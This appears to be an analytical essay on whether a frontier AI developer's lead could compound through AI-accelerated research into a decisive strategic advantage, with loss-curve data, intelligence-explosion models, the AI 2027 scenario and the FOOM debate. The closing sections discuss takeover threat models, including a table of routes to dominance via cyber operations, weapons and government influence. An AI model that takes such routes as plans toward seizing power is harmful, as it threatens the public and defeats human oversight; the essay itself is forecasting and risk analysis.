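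| 24 November 2025 | 150.3 | 150.0 | 0.3 |
| 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.9 | 5.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | −0.8 |

The lead of 8.4 points in December 2024 equaled seven months of progress at the current trend, but Anthropic closed nearly all of it in ten weeks. A comparison can therefore show one company far ahead or the two level, depending on the week chosen.

### The loss curves

An index of finished models reflects both pretraining and everything that comes after it. A change in architecture would more directly affect pretraining loss, which OpenAI published for the base versions of 13 models on 22 November 2026. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training.

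*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Since the loss is an average of negative logarithms, e^(−loss) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token. This probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%.

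Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model that appears on the chart. The factor depends a good deal on how the lines are drawn. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten.

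OpenAI's lead over a rival whose loss was 0.02 worse would have been 11 months at the old rate and would be six or seven weeks at the new one.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, going back to the first Claude in 2023. Nobody can tell from the two curves which company is ahead, because each company tests its models on its own code, and one company's code may be more predictable. The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and the negative logarithms add up to 20 for both. If one model divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses are 0.8 and 1.0.

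A difference like that also changes the slope, so even a figure such as OpenAI's loss falling by 0.156 a year can't be compared directly with one for Anthropic. The ratio between the slopes before and after a bend can still be compared. If one company's numbers were all 25% higher than another's, both of its slopes would be 25% steeper, and the ratio between them would stay the same.

Techkoll, citing METR's update, reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling. OpenAI's ratio of seven therefore reflects its slow progress in earlier years as much as its fast progress in 2026.

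### What bent OpenAI's curve?

A secret architecture is one possible explanation. A single better design would normally lower the loss once, after which the curve would return to its earlier slope. OpenAI's loss instead kept falling from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and fell again with the unreleased model. One architecture could do this only if its advantage grew quickly with scale, or if OpenAI introduced it gradually. Anthropic's loss also began falling faster in the same year, which would have to be a coincidence unless Anthropic had found something similar.

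The early part of the fall in loss also repeated earlier progress. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a loss similar to that of GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. OpenAI may have reached that loss with much less compute, which would be an improvement in method, but it doesn't publish the compute figures needed to confirm this.

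gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation, that OpenAI had a backlog. It had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the base model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the engineers had fixed the problem, they could apply everything their colleagues had learned in the meantime and use the computing power that had accumulated. Five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another big training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months.

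The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. The loss fell by 0.15 in the 44 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76, which existed by November 2026. That is about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. If the flat years were a delay, OpenAI's long-run progress looks much slower than the fast rate suggests, and the curve should flatten again when the backlog runs out. The unreleased model suggests that the backlog hadn't run out by November.

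Help from AI systems is the most discussed explanation, and it probably contributed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's assessment of Anthropic that additional AI labour had already made research about twice as fast. But that wouldn't make the loss fall four times faster, let alone seven. The effect would also probably build up gradually as the models improved, and show in other measures of progress.

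Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends in early 2026, when the loss curve does, as three METR researchers pointed out on 5 December. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in this respect before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, both indices could rise steadily while the loss curve bent.

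The bend could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test code is small. The sample size matters less for comparisons between models, because every model is tested on the same text and the errors largely cancel out. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 in the old units. The curve would then have fallen faster before 2026, making the bend milder, but a change made in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026.

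Of these explanations, the backlog seems the most likely to account for the largest part. It explains both why the curve was flat and why it later fell, and it doesn't require a secret breakthrough. It also shows that knowing a method isn't always enough. OpenAI knew as well as anyone that larger pretraining runs lower the loss, but for two years it couldn't make them work as it wanted, while Anthropic's loss kept falling.

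OpenAI nevertheless held the top score on the capability index for most of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, because its reasoning training made up for its weak pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point difference equals about 19 months of progress.

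Even if a new method did cause the bend, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it was a new architecture, because better data, a better optimiser and a bigger training run also lower the loss. Outsiders could separate these causes only if OpenAI published experiments that change one thing at a time, like the ones Gundlach and colleagues ran on small transformers. Outsiders also can't tell whether a new architecture is behind Anthropic's curve or any score on the capability index.

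### A speed-up that reached Anthropic later

Reasoning training is a better case for estimating how long a lead in method lasts, because outsiders know roughly what the method was. As nostalgebraist points out, the industry's best score began rising faster only once, in 2024, when OpenAI's scores did. Anthropic took the lead after its scores accelerated similarly in late 2025. If large-scale reasoning training caused both accelerations, OpenAI had the full benefit of the method for a little over a year before Anthropic did.

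The four months between o1-preview and R1 may be how long a rival needs to build a working version, while the much longer figure of a year or more may be how long it needs to improve as quickly as the inventor. Matching the inventor's pace is harder because it takes many training problems, software for running them, and experience of what goes wrong.

Epoch AI's scores support this only in part. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, then by about 21 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. The earlier rate was almost as high as OpenAI's in its fast period, which was about 16 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, only five months after OpenAI's first, so it can't have lacked the method for a year, though it may have used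 it on a smaller scale.

METR's assessment gives more weight to AI's contribution to Anthropic's research. It includes unreleased models and puts the company's recent trend at about 29 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. One version allowed for a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and the trend after the jump was only 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. Hiring may also explain some of the acceleration, since two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. The acceleration could also be partly noise, because the error bars are wide.

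The faster progress in 2024 also has more than one explanation. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute while answering and written reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on three of the four measures it checked, but not on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. "A little over a year" is therefore a rough upper estimate of how long OpenAI's advantage in reasoning training lasted, and five months is a reasonable lower one.

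### Models that outsiders can't use

These comparisons all use release dates, but companies have their models before they release them. The real lead is the public lead plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. If Anthropic held Claude 3 Opus back for two months, which is a guess, OpenAI's public lead of eleven and a half months was really a lead of sixteen and a half.

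The charts from late 2026 offer rare evidence of this gap. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that same month. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased November model, with a loss clearly below GPT-6.2 Astra's. While the two companies looked tied in public, each already had a better model it hadn't released, and outsiders couldn't tell which of the two was stronger.

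How much this hides depends on the model. Two of the unreleased models on METR's earlier chart have the same dates as public models and, by dprkay's reading, scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would hide about seven points of progress by keeping a model to itself for three months, more than the record margin that Fable 5.2 set in November.

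Public rankings can also leave out models that a company shows only to selected customers. Epoch AI's data to August 2026 contain no score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. dprkay considers that model so much better than Claude Opus 4.7 that it is hard not to see a jump. OpenAI's 5.8-point lead in April 2026 was measured against Opus 4.7.

A company can have a large advantage in method without appearing near the top of any ranking. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) described a private training recipe that matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run cost around $500,000. A second run, costing about $4 million, beat every openly available base model at predicting text. At r = 15, a 50-fold gain would put an otherwise equal rival about 17 months behind, but Magic had far fewer chips than the frontier developers. The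 comparison was also with open models, so the frontier developers may have had equally good recipes that they hadn't disclosed.

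## Whether a lead of months could compound

Since GPT-4, most leads among the best public models have lasted less than four months. That is little time to win customers, but such a lead could still compound if the leader uses its model for AI research, gets a better model from that research, and repeats the cycle faster than its rivals can. The leader might then keep its advantage even after everyone had learned its secret architecture.

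### The feedback loop

Davidson, of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the loop into three stages. First, a more capable model supplies more research labour, because it can do the work of more or better researchers. Second, the extra labour raises total research effort, though perhaps not by much if the researchers are already waiting for chips to run their experiments. Third, the extra effort produces an even more capable model.

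Even if better methods speed up research, progress can slow down, because ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Suppose a company needs 100 researcher-years to double the efficiency of its methods and 180 to double it again. If the first doubling also doubles the research the company can do in a year, the second takes 90% as long as the first. If the second doubling needs 250 researcher-years instead, it takes 25% longer than the first. Progress accelerates only if research output grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

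Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this condition with a single number, r. Each time the total research ever done on AI methods doubles, the efficiency of the methods doubles r times. (This isn't the r of the earlier calculations, which was the yearly growth in a rival's effective compute.) It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, and methods that are twice as efficient let the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then

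time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

The ratio is below one when r is above one. The table shows how long later doublings would take if the first took six months.

| r | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 7 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days |

Nobody knows which row applies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), while Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 1.4 for image recognition. Both figures come from years or decades of human research on narrow problems. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), so they consider slowing progress quite possible. Even with a high r, the acceleration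 must eventually end, because no method can be infinitely efficient.

### From a constant lag to a growing gap

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference between its models and the leader's keeps growing. The table shows how much more effective compute the leader has when the follower is always three months behind.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Leader's advantage |
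|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.3 times |
| 15-fold | 2.0 times |
| 100-fold | 3.2 times |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6 times |

Customers might not notice a three-month lead if growth is threefold a year, but with hundredfold growth, three months brings about as much progress as a full year at the slower rate.

Whether the lag grows depends on when the follower's research speeds up. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and its model doubles the speed of its research. After a year, the leader has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old speed, which puts it 27 months beyond the follower's starting point.

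| When the follower's research doubles in speed | Follower's progress after a year, in months at the old speed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 15 months |
| After three months, when it has built an equally good model | 21 | 3 months |
| At the same time as the leader's | 24 | 1.5 months |

If the companies are otherwise equal and each uses only its own models, the follower makes the same progress three months later. If the follower can buy the leader's model, it catches up faster than it would have without AI help. The lag grows only while the leader's research is faster than the follower's, so to widen its lead, the leader would have to keep the follower from getting a similar research model.

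The returns parameter, r, also affects whether one company's lead over another grows or shrinks. Suppose AI does all the research at both companies, they have the same chips, and the leader's methods are 7.6 times as efficient, equivalent to a nine-month lead if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The leader then has 7.6 times as much AI labour, but its further improvements are harder to find. If r is 1.2, it needs 5.4 times as much research as the follower for the same percentage improvement, so its methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. If r is 0.8, it needs 12.6 times as much research and its methods improve 0.6 times as fast, so the efficiency gap would shrink even if no secrets leaked.

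### Kokotajlo, Forethought and AI 2027

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one company could pull away even if AI progresses gradually across many competing projects. People who expect such a lead often imagine a single AI system that improves itself within days. Kokotajlo compares gradual AI progress to the Industrial Revolution, when some countries were decades ahead of others in technology. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead then.

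In Kokotajlo's argument, the leading developer extends its lead by keeping its own innovations secret while using those that others reveal. Its stock of secrets grows only if AI speeds up discoveries more than leaks, and Kokotajlo accepted that the argument fails if AI makes secrets leak ten times as fast. In the later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of the argument's key steps "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

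The 2019 argument rests mainly on an analogy, while in Forethought's work, Davidson and Houlden try to calculate how fast the loop would run. They imagine AI has fully automated AI research and assume this immediately speeds up progress in methods by a factor of 2 to 32. Combining this with their range for r and a guess about how far methods can improve before reaching physical limits, they estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

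If three years of progress took one year, at an even pace, a company that automated its research nine months before anyone else would gain more than two years' worth of progress in those nine months. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities depend on ranges they chose by judgement. Their model also describes either one company or the whole field, so we can't use it to estimate how long the follower would have to wait.

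*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of how a new architecture might fit into the loop of AI speeding up AI research. In early 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using its model Agent-2 to improve its methods three times as fast. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain find two breakthroughs. One is a new design that lets a model reason without writing everything down as text, by feeding long lists of its internal numbers back into itself. These lists can carry far more information than a word. The next model, Agent-3, raises the speed-up to fourfold.

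The stolen model doesn't contain the new design, so the theft gives China only part of what OpenBrain knows a month later. The loop could plausibly protect a leader this way, by letting it replace its secrets faster than others steal them. But in real life, researchers at Meta published a small version of the idea in 2024, so OpenBrain's private advantage is mostly in making it work at scale. Even with the new design, OpenBrain is still only about two months ahead of its Chinese rival in the scenario's autumn of 2027, though by then two months is a large difference in capability.

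Several of the people behind *AI 2027* now expect the loop to run even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has already made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. If nobody deliberately slows down much, they all consider it likely that 2027 will bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers working without AI. Their several methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but most of the methods depend on the same recent data from one company.

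### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

Most of that data comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

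METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the capability index. It compared growth in the scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

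METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The figure of 1.7 comes roughly from these two judgements, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

The speed-up is better established than its cause. Nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's scores may have accelerated because the company began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. That kind of speed-up would end once Anthropic caught up, and it wouldn't be a feedback loop. METR saw internal evidence that might settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence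 makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a second study elsewhere would be, because both worked from Anthropic's records.

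OpenAI says its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March (Huxiu, *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速*, 2026). In September the company counted 3.1 workdays of agent labour for each human workday (Constantin, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, 2026). Neither figure measures how much faster OpenAI's models improve. An agent might spend its workday on an experiment that an experienced researcher would have skipped.

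AI models are still weak at choosing the right experiment. In November METR published tests that included tasks requiring judgement, and asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness could severely limit the loop. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would be only ten times as fast. If people did half the work, it would be twice as fast.

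A lead will compound only if the speed-up from AI keeps growing as the models improve, so a doubling in speed is not enough by itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the speed-up does keep growing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues try one calculation in which AI's contribution rose from a factor of 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. Two points, one of them assumed, are weak evidence for a trend, but an increase is plausible because the models clearly got better at research in those months.

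OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more cautious prediction in November when he published the company's loss curve. AI had recently produced a great many results in mathematics in a short time, and he wrote that a "similar avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining could conceivably come as early as 2027, according to overfeed.news. "Conceivably" doesn't imply any particular probability, and he was arguing for shared limits on AI, which seem more urgent if an avalanche is near. But he knows far more than outsiders about what OpenAI's research agents can do.

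In an avalanche, the leader's agents could build dozens of further improvements on a secret architecture before anyone else had it. But they, or the agents of a rival that had never learned the secret, could also make that architecture obsolete within months. In mathematics, the results came from more than one company. If an avalanche started at Anthropic and OpenAI in the same quarter, it would widen their lead over everyone else but might barely change the gap between them.

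### Whether chips would hold research back

AI can supply more research labour in a day, but new chips take much longer. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how well one input can replace another. For research labour L and compute for experiments C, a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight is

research effort = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If only labour grows, research effort hits a ceiling when σ is below one, but not when σ is one or higher. The table starts from C = L = 1 and shows how much faster research becomes with more labour and the same chips.

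| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | About 500 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of about 2.6, which would let the loop run freely. They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the best current models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow, so the same chips allow fewer of them. Under this assumption, σ was about zero, which would stop the loop.

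It is hard to choose between such different estimates with data from four companies, and neither estimate covers a period when AI did much of the research. Economists often find values between about 0.4 and 0.9 for capital and labour in ordinary industries, but replacing factory workers with machines may have little in common with getting better at choosing experiments in a laboratory. Good researchers can learn more from each experiment or find a way to test an idea on a small model.

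Evidence from 2026 counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. Davidson points out that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although its training compute didn't grow any faster. This is consistent with the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of an important bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

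Limited substitution also makes it harder for the loop to accelerate. If doubling the labour increases research effort by only about 40%, acceleration requires an r above 2 rather than above 1. Davidson and Houlden's midpoint of 1.2 is well below that.

A new architecture could be especially hard to find with a fixed supply of chips, because small tests can miss a design that helps only at large scale. Davidson suggests that much progress may depend on methods that help only at large scale. If so, the company with the most chips for large experiments would have an advantage over the company with the best research model.

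### Followers with similar models

The strongest reason to doubt that a short lead will compound is that the follower usually has a fairly good model too. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on the capability index, and for some time each had matched the other's models within a few months. If AI makes research 3 times faster at one company and 2.8 times faster at the other, the field moves quickly but the leader gains very little on its rival.

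A follower can also rent the leader's model. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model internal, which costs it revenue, but followers will then use its second-best model unless it holds back every model that would help with their research. The loop favours a leader most when research ability appears rather suddenly, so that a model from three months earlier is of little use to a researcher. The rise in OpenAI's task completion from 23% to 46% over seven months looks more gradual than that.

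The leader's discoveries will also spread. Faster research gives the leader more to protect, and its agents may need access to much of the company's code to work well. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A rival with stolen weights could use the AI researcher without the training run that a stolen architecture would require. In the three-month example, stealing the weights could bring the follower's research up to the leader's speed in weeks.

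Followers also have an easier job than the leader. They can look for ideas the leader has already used up, and they know from its success that some of these work. Diminishing returns therefore tend to narrow the gap between companies, while a research model that only the leader has widens it. The calculation with r compares these two effects, but it leaves out leaks, hints and purchases of the leader's model, all of which help the follower.

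However, even a brief difference in research speed could leave the leader ahead after the difference ends. Agents working at ten times the follower's speed for a month would produce ten months of ordinary progress, while the follower made one. A rival that then got the same agents would still have nine months of progress to make up, though it could do so in slightly less than a month. Whether that counts as a durable lead depends on what the leader manages to do in that month.

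### A nine-month lead, worked through

Suppose a secret architecture puts a company nine months ahead of its closest rival, and the rival learns the design after six months. The example makes these further assumptions:

- Both companies' effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from larger training runs and threefold from better methods.
- The leader's new model makes its research on methods two or ten times as fast from the first day. The rival's research continues at the normal speed for at least the first six months.
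- Faster research doesn't make anyone's supply of chips grow faster.
- When the rival learns the architecture, it can use it at once, which is generous given how long a training run takes. It doesn't learn what else the leader found in those six months.

At twice normal speed, the leader's methods improve by an extra factor of 3^0.5, or 1.7, in six months. At ten times normal speed, the extra factor is 3^4.5, or about 140. The leak removes the architecture's 7.6-fold advantage, but the leader keeps these later gains. The table gives the rival's lag in months.

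| | Research twice as fast | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 9 |
| Month 6, just before the leak | 11 | 31 |
| Month 6, just after the leak | 2.4 | 22 |
| Month 12, if the rival's research never speeds up | 4.9 | 44 |
| Month 12, if the rival gets an equally good research model in month 6 | 1.7 | 4.7 |

If the leader's research model makes its research twice as fast, most of the lead disappears when the architecture leaks, and a rival with its own research model is soon less than two months behind. But the leader can lose its original secret and still be further ahead than when it started if its research is ten times as fast, because the architecture has already given it a research model that nobody else had.

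The lag depends mostly on whether the rival has access to a similar research model. In the tenfold case, access cuts the lag at month 12 from 44 months to under five. The date of the leak matters much less. If the rival's research never speeds up, its lag at month 12 is the same whether it learned the architecture in month 3 or month 11, because by then the leader's advantage comes entirely from things the leak didn't reveal. If the leak also included those later discoveries and the research model, the lead would drop to zero in both columns.

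The tenfold column probably overstates the leader's advantage. It implies that methods improve about 59,000-fold in a year and makes no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A tenfold speed-up would also need far more than ten times the labour if chips are a bottleneck. With σ at 0.7, no amount of labour would make research more than five times as fast.

The twofold column is closer to what METR found at Anthropic, but it too assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rival's research at all in the first six months. Suppose instead that the leader has the 1.7-fold overall speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimate for November 2026, and that the rival has the 1.2-fold speed-up they try for May. The leader would then gain half a month of ordinary progress on the rival each month, or three months' worth over six months. The rival could make that up in two and a half months at its 1.2-fold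 pace. On these numbers, the loop would add something to a secret architecture's lead but wouldn't make it last for years.

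## When a technical lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage

GPT-4 stayed ahead of every rival for most of a year, but that lead gave OpenAI no power over them. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage large enough for complete world domination, which would require a much bigger lead than GPT-4's or one that arrived too fast for anyone to respond.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom assessed whether a lead would be decisive by comparing the gap between the leading project and the next with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts two weeks and the closest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts ten years, a three-month gap is only 2.5% of that time, and several projects will go through the takeoff at the same time. Bostrom thought a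 takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

He expressed the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving the AI divided by how hard it is to improve. An AI that does its own research adds to that effort, which creates the feedback loop described in the previous section.

To estimate the gap between a leader and its followers, Bostrom looked at past technology races. China kept silk-making secret for thousands of years, and Europeans took about a thousand years to learn to make porcelain. The gaps in 20th-century races were much shorter.

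| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under a month |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

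None of these leads brought world domination, not even the United States' four years as the only nuclear power. Bostrom pointed out that it could in theory have used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force. Instead, it proposed in 1946 to hand nuclear technology to an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States also had only about nine bombs that year, and 50 in 1948. Bostrom thought an AI might not share the scruples and internal disagreements that held American leaders back.

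Today's gaps are at the short end of this range. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the takeoff lasted a year, a rival four months behind would start when the leader was a third of the way through. The leader would finish before that rival started only if the takeoff lasted weeks or a few months.

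### Could a single insight do it?

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours. By "FOOM", he meant a jump that would make the AI far smarter than anything else around and soon able to produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

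He thought a few good ideas might be enough, and his main evidence was the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have built rockets. If a modest change in design made that much difference, a small team might find another such change, and an AI that could redesign itself might find several in a row. He also expected each project's AI to have its own internal design, so rivals couldn't just buy the parts they lacked.

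Robin Hanson, an economist, thought that intelligence was mostly a large stock of knowledge and useful tools. On this view, companies specialise in part of that stock and buy, copy or trade for the rest, which is why no single company has ever outgrown the world economy. Hanson also noted that the people who started farming and industry gained on everyone else, but that latecomers to industry caught up faster than latecomers to farming had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his expectation as a gradual change like those two revolutions.

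Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc, a project that had employed people since 1984 to type in common knowledge by hand. Hanson thought the approach was reasonable, and Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. Yudkowsky was right about that. Language models learned far more from raw text than anyone typed into Cyc, using a design whose central formula fits on one line. The history of architectures also fits his view in one respect, because a couple of large steps account for most of the measured gains.

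Yudkowsky was less accurate about who would benefit. The transformer was about as close to a single decisive insight as the field has had, but it didn't give a small team a lasting lead. Its capabilities became clear only after it was trained with enormous amounts of data and computing power, and by then other developers had read the paper. Developers exchange ideas through papers, published weights and hiring each other's former staff, though they don't trade modules as Hanson imagined. Big ideas have been rarer and larger than Hanson expected, but their benefits have spread about as widely as he predicted.

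Neither of them has won on speed, because no AI has yet gone through the kind of takeoff they were arguing about.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a different reason to doubt that one project would win. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. Before any AI is smart enough to take over the world, the leader's rivals will therefore have AI that is nearly as good, and their economies and armies will already be using it.

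Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so it left a large, easy improvement unmade. AI developers are trying as hard as they can to improve their systems, so they are less likely to miss one that size.

He also proposed a test. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At a typical 3%, doubling takes 23 years, so the test is still far from being settled.

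The premise of his argument looks good so far. In November 2026, OpenAI took eight days to roughly match Anthropic's record score. The weak point is the step from "nearly as good" to "nearly as useful". A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have far less than 95% of the ability. If an AI can do research without people only once it has the last idea, being one idea behind could matter a great deal.

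### From capability to power

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but he only got rich, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is a similar technology, a lead of a year or two will make the leader wealthy and do little else. To gain more than wealth, the leader has to use its models to secure a lasting advantage before its rivals have equally good ones.

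It could try four routes. The times in this table are rough guesses for a company whose models are well ahead of everyone else's.

| Route | First results | Time to dominance | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing much of the economy | Months | Five years or more | Chips, competitors, taxes, competition law |
| Cyber operations | Days or weeks | Unlikely to be enough alone | Repairs, disconnected systems, retaliation |
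| New weapons | Months, for designs | Several years | Factories, materials, testing, nuclear deterrence |
| Influence over a government | Weeks or months | One to several years | Courts, elections, rival officials |

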